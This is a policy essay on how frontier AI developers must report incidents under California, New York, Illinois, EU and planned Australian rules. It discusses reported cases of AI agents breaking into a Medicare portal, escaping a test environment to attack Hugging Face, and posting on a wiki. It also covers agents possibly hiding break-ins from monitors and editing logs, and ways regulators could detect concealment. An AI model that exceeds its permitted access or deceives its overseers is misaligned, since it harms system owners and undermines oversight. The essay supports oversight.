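California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers write these summaries themselves and normally send them every three months, but they can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. (New York's office has to agree to the schedule.) Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They must keep the full versions for five years, but SB 53 gives no official a right to read them.

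A state can still use its powers under other laws, as California's attorney general did when he subpoenaed OpenAI. But officials usually issue a subpoena after they begin to suspect a problem, and they may never suspect an incident that goes unreported.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give it all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. The law doesn't provide for back-checks, and the state receives only a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

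The Illinois Act also leaves it unclear whether these auditors will look for unreported incidents. The audit covers compliance with section 10, which deals with safety frameworks and publications, while the duty to report incidents is in section 15. An auditor could still look for them indirectly, because section 10 requires a developer to follow its framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Another section, on equivalent federal rules, refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting" as though the Act already required them. But an auditor that read its task narrowly could approve a developer's procedures without checking whether the developer had left any incidents out of its reports.

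### Confidential reports

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Confidentiality lowers *r*, the developer's loss from reporting, by sparing it bad publicity. But a records request like the one that exposed the infection at Texas A&M would not obtain the reports, so outsiders can't compare them with what they know.

The states will instead publish annual summaries that don't name developers. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois' by 1 January 2029. Until California publishes its first summary, the public has no official count of the reports it has received. If only a few incidents qualify each year, the summaries may contain little detail, because almost any description would identify the developer.

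Members of the public can also send reports to the same state offices. For example, the researchers who discovered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could have used California's channel. That office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

### False statements and silent employees

California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. A statement made in good faith does not break these rules if it was reasonable in the circumstances. New York and Illinois have the same rules and exception.

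The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers public statements as well as reports to the state, so in that respect it is broader than the European rule on answers to the Commission's requests. It covers fewer subjects than the NRC's rule on complete and accurate information. A developer that misdescribed a break-in that posed no catastrophic risk might not have broken the ban. A prosecutor might then use other laws, as the Justice Department did with Cruise.

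California and Illinois bar frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who alert the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager to a violation of the state's Act, or to a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Illinois also protects reports to its state emergency agency. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who merely noticed an intrusion in the logs might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

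California's law gives covered employees more help in court than Illinois' does. In California, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Both states require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share its contents with directors every quarter.

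New York's Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law protects workers who report violations or dangers to public safety. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors and former staff. The directive can protect a person who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report. The special protections in California and Illinois do not mention disclosures to the press or to an organisation that an AI agent has attacked.

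### Would OpenAI have had to report the Medicare breach?

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August and told Services Australia on 10 September. To see what each law would have required, suppose that all four were in force and covered the incident, and that the agent used a model above their computing thresholds.

OpenAI would probably not have had to report the intrusion under the laws of the three American states. Nobody stole the model's weights, and nobody died or was hurt. The intrusion was arguably a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, but it caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

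The remaining category of incident is deception. The exception for tests would not have helped OpenAI, since the agent was supposed to be researching medical spending, not demonstrating deceit. But the agent got past the portal's security and does not appear to have deceived OpenAI. Even if it had hidden the break-in from OpenAI's monitors, the deception would have had to demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. The laws give no standard for judging that. A regulator might argue that a model that breaks into a government website and hides it could do the same to a power grid, while a developer might reply that the portal's security was unusually weak.

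The European definition comes closer to covering the breach, but it does not clearly do so. The portal held statistics, so its outage did not seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, and there is no sign of serious damage to property. Reading patients' records could have breached data protection obligations, which protect a fundamental right, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read any. The code of practice gives companies five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including a cyberattack. It is unclear whether this adds a type of incident to the Act's list or only sets the deadline for breaches that cause one of the listed harms. Services Australia rated the impact "low", which would make it harder to call the breach serious under either reading.

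It is also unclear whether the Act requires a report if the agent ran on an unreleased model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, tells companies to report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves. The state laws are clearer because they cover models still in training and require the report to indicate whether the incident involved internal use.

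| Law | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Main uncertainty | Recipient | Last day to report, if it qualified and OpenAI learned of it on 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not under the Act, arguably under the code | Whether the code adds cyberattacks to the Act's list, and whether the Act covers unreleased models | AI Office | 17 August under the code |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | What demonstrates a "materially increased" catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 27 August |
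| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 15 August |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | As in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 15 August |

OpenAI may have known before 12 August, which would make the dates earlier. It emailed Services Australia 26 days after the earliest date and two weeks after the latest.

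None of these reports would have gone to Services Australia. The incident-reporting rules in the four laws require a developer to tell a regulator, not the owner of the system its model broke into. California and Illinois let officials pass a report to their own state governments and the federal government but do not mention foreign ones. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign agency. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the table while the portal's owner still did not know about the weakness.

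There is a stronger case that the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. This subverted OpenAI's own controls, but whether it involved "deceptive techniques" depends on how the agents did it, since exploiting a software flaw does not necessarily deceive anyone. SB 53 was already in force, so if the attack qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to tell California. Because the reports are confidential, the public does not know whether it did.

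### OpenAI's report to the European Commission

OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesperson, said on 7 September that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that a company had to be precise about the measures it intended to take, according to Hennis. The Commission was examining the report and remained in contact with OpenAI, but had not announced any enforcement step.

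The Commission did not say which article OpenAI had filed the report under. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists incident reporting among the duties that began on 2 August 2025, so the duty applied throughout the episode. The power to fine had existed for about a month when Regnier spoke. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known of the wiki incident for weeks. If so, and if the incident was reportable, the undisclosed filing date would help show whether OpenAI delayed unduly. The Commission could use Article 91 to demand internal records showing when OpenAI found out.

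The incident may not have been reportable, however. Hennis argues that a dormant wiki filling up with agents' messages falls far short of serious harm to property, and that nothing published points to any of the other harms on the Act's list. If so, OpenAI did not have to report it, and the report could not have been late under Article 55.

A company might report a borderline incident because the code declares that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this wording addresses companies' temptation to argue that such incidents fall below the reporting threshold. OpenAI had also just conceded publicly that its disclosure practices needed to expand, so relying on a narrow definition would have looked bad. Both explanations are inferences, since OpenAI has not explained the filing. The declaration doesn't bind a court or another country's regulator,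 so a report may still expose a company to claims elsewhere.

The code's listed methods for monitoring models after release include watching public forums and social media for patterns of use, which is one way to detect this kind of incident. OpenAI might have found the agents that way, although it has not said how it learned of them.

### The alleged violations in California

The most detailed public allegation under SB 53 concerns missing risk assessments rather than a hidden incident. The law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI committed to assigning every new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI has promised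 to apply.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did publish assessments under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for its cyber abilities. But according to the Midas Project, that policy does not cover loss of control, the danger the rogue agents had just shown.

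OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulatory requirements. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, replied in effect that SB 53 lets a company choose its own rules but requires it to follow them. His reading fits the statute, which penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". OpenAI's best answer would be that it assessed the risks and that the framework did not require it to publish the tiers in the form the Midas Project expected.

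Only the attorney general can bring a case, so the allegations remain untested unless he does or OpenAI concedes them. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty for the three releases would be $3 million.

The dispute also suggests how SB 53 might reach incidents that its definition leaves out. Suppose a developer's framework promised that if its agents broke into a system, the developer would notify the owner within five days. Failing to do so would be a violation even if the break-in was not a critical safety incident. Developers have a reason not to promise this, because it would expose them to fines that a vaguer framework would avoid. They can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

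The state laws cap the fine for each violation but also leave open whether a report that is 100 days late counts as one violation or 100. New York and Illinois do charge by the day for a more trivial failure. A large developer owes $1,000 for each day it fails to file its registration details, such as its address and principal owners.

### Federal law and the White House accord

A federal law could override all three state statutes, and California's expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it. If federal reporting rules instead exist alongside the state laws, developers could comply by following federal rules that a state has designated as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only federal rules that also require independent audits.

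President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress does not appear to have passed any such measure by early December 2026.

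Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke the accord by hiding an incident would risk embarrassment and political displeasure but could not be fined under it.

### Australia's plans

Australia's government responded to the Medicare breach on 10 November by announcing an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks.

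The planned duties and penalties will not bind anyone until Parliament passes legislation, which is unlikely before 2027. The government has also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it commissioned after the breach, and says it has begun to implement them. It has published the recommendations but not the full review, and Albanese suggested that it withheld the rest for national security reasons.

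A duty to report cybersecurity incidents would suit the Medicare case better than any of the four existing laws, because it would not depend on deaths or billion-dollar losses. The report would also go to the government whose website the agent had entered. How well the duty works will depend largely on details the government has yet to settle, such as how many hours "rapidly" means and whether the time starts at the first suspicion or at the end of an investigation. The law would also have to bind a company whose agents run on computers abroad.

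One recommendation is for agencies to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Another suggestion is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Hacking laws usually require a person who intended the intrusion, and there may be no such person when an agent breaks into a website on its own initiative. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

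Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. When a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

Without some form of leniency, the proposed offence could discourage reporting, because a developer that reported a break-in would be giving prosecutors evidence that its model had caused harm.

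The regulator will also need people who can understand what a developer shows them, as suggested by the warnings that inspectors missed at Davis-Besse. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people were in the plan and how the public would know they were capable.

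## Inspection powers and penalties suited to AI developers

Inspectors at a nuclear plant or a vaccine factory can examine equipment and stock, but at an AI developer they would mostly examine records of what the company's models did. The developer itself may not know what those records contain. FirstEnergy's engineers had seen the deposits on their reactor head, whereas OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that companies that deploy an agent might not be able to see its downstream effects.

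The harm may also occur in another country, outside the jurisdiction of the authority that supervises the developer. Because only a few companies train the most capable models, regulators also have little data on past incidents. The study of late medical device reports covered more than 3,000 manufacturers, but a regulator of frontier developers might oversee fewer than ten, too few to learn by comparing them which rules make developers more honest.

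### Logs that a regulator can search

Developers can log the instructions an agent receives, the reasoning it writes down, the commands it runs and the requests it sends to outside websites. A law could require developers to keep these logs from training and evaluation runs, and to search them when a regulator asks. A two-year retention period would have covered every OpenAI incident described earlier.

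After a complaint from Services Australia, an official could ask OpenAI for a record of every request its agents had sent to the portal. Even without a complaint, the official could ask for a list of outside systems where an agent had guessed a password or exploited a software flaw. The list could expose incidents that the victims never noticed, which are the easiest for a developer to hide.

A search covers only the logs that exist, so the regulator also has to check that none are missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes records of how a company allocates its computing power among the information that auditors should see. An inspector could compare those records with the logs. If the company's computers carried out 10,000 runs in a month and the archive holds logs for 9,940, the developer has to account for the other 60.

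A developer could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, which is a short code calculated from the files. Changing one character in the logs would produce a different code, so the regulator could detect later editing. Because nobody can reconstruct the logs from the code, the regulator could do this without holding any of the company's secrets. A hash does not help if the developer never recorded the event, or if an agent altered the log before the computer calculated the hash. The law would therefore have to specify what developers record, and developers would have to store the logs where agents cannot change them.

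The volume of logs is a serious objection. OpenAI's review of past agent activity covered 50 petabytes, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

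Regulators can look for concealed incidents without reading the full logs. A list of outgoing requests is much smaller and easier to search. Officials could also test a developer's screening software by planting records of invented break-ins among the real logs. If the software flagged 90 out of 100, it would probably miss about a tenth of similar real ones. Reading a random sample is less useful for finding rare incidents. If officials read 3,000 runs that the software had passed and found no incident, they could be 95% confident that no more than about one in 1,000 contained one, which could still mean 10,000 incidents across 10 million runs.

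Developers also object that logs and source code contain trade secrets and security details that thieves could use. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Keeping the logs on the developer's premises would also avoid creating a government archive that hackers could attack.

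Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with publication than with inspection. The information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what its developer regards as crucial intellectual property, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A regulator could see all the evidence and publish only its conclusion, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

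### Unannounced requests and private interviews

If a developer knows which logs an official will request next week, it has time to alter them or agree on an innocent explanation. An official making an unannounced request might pick 20 runs at random one morning, require the logs by evening and interview the engineers responsible the same day. At an AI developer, a right to enter the offices may matter less than immediate electronic access and an order barring the company from deleting anything.

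California subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's first set of misalignment reports covered six cases. The 80 incidents are an allegation, and the state may count incidents differently from OpenAI, but a gap that wide is a reason to let regulators search the company's logs themselves.

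Interviews can reveal information missing from the logs, such as who decided that an event was not worth reporting. But employees may be too frightened to answer. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed it had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

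Whichever account is right, an engineer who has heard about the dismissals may not volunteer information to an inspector. A law could give every employee the right to speak to the regulator without a manager or company lawyer present, and forbid the company from asking what they said. It could also void instructions like the one Southern Water's solicitor gave staff not to communicate with officers.

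### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Both companies said evaluators should have editorial independence, but Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

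Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own funds.

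On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months. OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may interview. |
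| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits. The scope is narrower than METR had proposed. |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI, which approves the staff and any extra access. |
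| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. |

These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not "employee-like". None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who helped find the German wiki edits. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes her as saying that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to expose a hidden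 incident would probably look for another route. By contrast, the NRC's resident inspectors have the same immediate access to a nuclear plant as its staff.

The assessors also face significant restrictions on what they can publish. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an internal model can also break into an outside system. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and the published terms describe no route to a regulator.

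The agreements have some strengths. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can explain publicly how the conditions limited its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the pilot. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to accept any. But he pointed out that none of the four assessments tests whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

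The assessors might come across an unreported incident in the material they review, but finding one is not their main task. A law could make embedded evaluators a safeguard against concealment by requiring them to tell the regulator promptly about any reportable incident they discover, whatever their contract with the developer allows them to publish. In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is sensible for a software flaw that others could exploit, but it should not delay notice to a regulator or a victim.

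### Auditors the developer does not choose

Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. An AI regulator could instead charge each developer a levy, pay auditors a fixed fee from the proceeds and assign them to developers at random, copying the reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

Assigning auditors at random requires a pool of competent auditors with no stake in the companies. The current pool is small, and its members have often worked for the developers they would audit. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting more auditors and requiring a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. They also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which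 could gain business from compulsory audits. That does not invalidate the proposal, but it is a reason to have a separate body control standards and fees.

Back-checks would also need to work differently with so few companies. If the regulator repeated 20% of the audits of six developers, it would check about one a year. It could instead repeat 20% of the tests within every audit. If an auditor invented 10 of 200 results, repeating 40 tests chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one invented result.

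Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second, which requires more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, so a clean audit today does not rule out that a developer has hidden something.

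Regulators' lack of expertise is a problem for audits as well as inspections. Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors would spare governments from having to supply all the technical skill themselves, but the government would still need enough skill to recognise a poor audit. Finding a concealed incident is a more limited task than predicting a model's behaviour. Even specialists struggle to predict how a model will behave outside the settings in which they test it, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But an investigator who wants to know whether an agent entered a government website in June can look for the connection in the logs of both computers. Regulators could start by hiring people who already investigate computer break-ins.

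### Near misses

Most warnings come from events that harm nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which draws lessons from nine American industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, laws that require a report only after a death or a billion-dollar loss will leave regulators without most of the evidence. In an industry with few companies and few disasters, near misses may be the only incidents frequent enough to study.

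Wei and Heim explain that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people will not volunteer information that leads to a fine. When American railways set up a scheme modelled on aviation's confidential reporting to NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. AI developers might also stay out, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their industry has almost none of the unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

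A legislature could therefore require developers to report near misses but promise not to fine them for the events they report. If an agent escaped its test environment but reached no outside system, the developer would send a short account to a body separate from the regulator and face no penalty. If the agent had entered somebody else's system, the ordinary duty to report would apply. The regulator could still penalise a developer for failing to report a near miss, and could search logs to find omissions.

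Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because a description of the model might reveal which of a few companies made it. The receiving body could publish the technical cause first and describe the circumstances only once it had several similar cases. A standard form would make those cases comparable. The sample form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model's version, how autonomously it was working, which outside tools it could use and which safeguards were in place.

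A reportable event needs a precise definition, because companies exploit gaps. Wei and Heim describe research on American state laws that required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. Australia's rapid review recommended considering mandatory reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That wording would cover the Medicare breach without requiring proof of harm, though a law would need to define "misaligned" far more precisely.

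### A channel that staff answer at all hours

OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for about 36 hours. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, has said that the time between detecting a software weakness and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is right, attackers could have exploited a newly discovered weakness about a day before the agency's staff opened the email.

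The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point, the National Response Center, which takes reports of events such as pollution and railway accidents and passes them to the responsible agencies. A similar centre for AI incidents could take a developer's call, warn the owner of the affected system and alert the national cybersecurity agency. Keeping one desk staffed at all hours takes about five full-time employees. The duty officer would need authority to act, because only forwarding an email to the day staff would save little time. The centre could test its response with mock reports in the middle of the night.

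Developers could report an incident before they finish investigating it. Wei and Heim suggest a short initial report for serious incidents, with details to follow, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests asking for more documentation as severity increases. The centre would also need contacts abroad, since an agent run in California can damage a system in Sydney. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police said they had not investigated the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. An agreement between governments could require the developer's home regulator to pass on each report within hours. Without one, the affected country depends on the developer to notify the right agency.

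A public channel can also attract so many complaints that staff overlook the serious ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommends filtering out spurious reports. Software could group duplicates and rank reports by urgency, but people should check a sample of those it ranks lowest.

Outsiders' reports would also help the regulator estimate how much developers conceal. Suppose outsiders discover 20 incidents in a year, and the regulator finds that developers had already reported 15 of them. The best estimate is that developers report 75% of incidents, but with only 20 cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%. The estimate would also be too high or too low if developers report the incidents that outsiders notice at a different rate from the rest. With so few cases, investigators can learn more from examining each one thoroughly than from calculating a reporting rate.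 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an investigative safety board that would look for the root causes of significant AI incidents.

### When the penalty makes hiding unprofitable

The incentive inequality from the first section shows how far California's $1 million cap and the AI Act's 3% of worldwide turnover could deter a developer from hiding an incident. The following comparison rests on these assumptions:

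- The developer knows about the incident and has a legal duty to report it.
- It cares only about its expected costs, and uses its own estimate of the detection probability, *p*.
- Reporting costs *r*, including any fine for the incident itself, repairs, lawsuits and lost business. A developer that hides the incident pays the same *r* if the regulator finds out, and nothing otherwise.
- The regulator imposes the whole maximum as a concealment penalty, on top of *r*, and counts one violation.
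- The developer's annual turnover is $10 billion, so 3% is $300 million.

With a concealment penalty of *C*, reporting is cheaper when *r* is less than *Cp*/(1 − *p*).

| Detection probability | With a $1 million penalty, reporting is cheaper if it costs less than | With a $300 million penalty, reporting is cheaper if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $53,000 | $15.8 million |
| 10% | $111,000 | $33.3 million |
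| 25% | $333,000 | $100 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $300 million |
| 75% | $3 million | $900 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $2.7 billion |

The $1 million penalty can make reporting worthwhile when an incident costs little to admit. If a report would cost $200,000 in staff time and repairs, the developer should report when it puts the chance of detection above 17%. If the report would delay a product and cost $20 million, that threshold rises to 95%. The $300 million penalty lowers it to about 6%. Even the larger penalty is weak if disclosure would threaten a company's fundraising or main product. For a $500 million loss, the threshold is 62.5%.

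Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth of it, every dollar limit in the table also falls to a tenth. A penalty set as a percentage of turnover at least grows with the company, whereas a $1 million penalty deters less as a developer's revenue rises. For a developer with turnover of $500 million, a 3% penalty would be $15 million. With a 25% chance of detection, it would deter concealment only if the incident cost less than $5 million to report.

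Better inspection can substitute for a much larger fine. Raising the probability of detection from 5% to 50% changes the table's limits as much as multiplying the penalty by 19. Log searches and protected interviews might therefore do more than modestly raising a state's $1 million cap, but even with a 50% chance of detection, that cap would not be enough to deter concealment of a $20 million incident.

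### Daily penalties and limits on deployment

A penalty that grows each day gives a developer a reason to report early. Suppose the law charged $1 million for every day between the deadline and the day the regulator learned of the incident. If an incident costs $20 million to report and the chance of detection is 25%, the concealment penalty has to exceed $60 million to deter concealment. The accumulated charges would reach that amount after 60 days.

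However, a daily penalty can also discourage a developer that has already missed the deadline from reporting. Suppose it has hidden the $20 million incident for 60 days, and believes there is a 50% chance that the regulator will discover it on day 100 and a 50% chance that it will never be discovered. Reporting now would cost $20 million plus $60 million in daily charges, or $80 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of half of $120 million, or $60 million, so the developer stays silent. If developers paid only a tenth of the daily rate when they reported an incident before anyone else exposed it, reporting on day 60 would cost $26 million. The developer would then report, and would still save money by reporting sooner.

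Limits on deployment can cost more than any fine. If a model earns $5 million in profit a day, a 60-day ban on selling it costs $300 million, the same as the 3% penalty in the earlier example. The effect on reporting depends on whether an honest developer would face the same ban:

| | Ban after an honest report | Ban after concealment | Detection probability above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
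| Same ban for everyone | 60 days | 60 days | 99.7% |
| Shorter ban for prompt reporters | 10 days | 60 days | 22% |

In both rows, we assume that reporting otherwise costs $20 million and that the developer also pays a $1 million fine for concealment. The regulator may need to stop a dangerous model however it learns of the danger, but the extra days of suspension should depend on the developer's dishonesty.

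A sales ban would not affect models that a company uses only internally. For those, the regulator could block agents' internet access until the developer showed that its monitoring could detect a break-in. This would reduce the danger as well as punish the company. Governments might hesitate to restrict a model that their own agencies rely on, just as the FDA hesitated to stop Emergent during the pandemic. They could make the threat of restrictions more credible by keeping contracts with more than one developer.

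### Making it worthwhile to search

All these penalties depend on the developer knowing about the incident. A strict duty to report what it finds could discourage it from searching its logs. Suppose a search would cost $5 million and has a one in five chance of revealing an incident that would cost $20 million to report. The developer's expected cost if it searches is $9 million ($5 million for the search plus a fifth of $20 million). If it does not search, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering any incident that exists, its expected cost is only $400,000. A larger concealment penalty would not change this comparison.

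A legislature could require regular searches and penalise developers that skip them. A penalty that applied only after outsiders discovered an incident would have to exceed $430 million to deter skipping, because there is only a 2% chance that an incident exists and outsiders find it. Checking whether a developer ran the required search is much easier than finding a hidden incident. If an auditor would notice a missing search 90% of the time, a penalty of about $9.6 million would be enough, though that is still nearly ten times California's cap.

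A developer could technically meet such a duty with a careless search, so the auditor would also have to test the search's quality, for example by planting records for it to find. The regulator could also reduce fines for incidents that a developer finds and reports, provided the developer warns the victim at once. Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics, but has not yet set the deadline. To give developers a reason to search their logs, that protection would have to cover old incidents they find there, with the deadline running from the day they find them.
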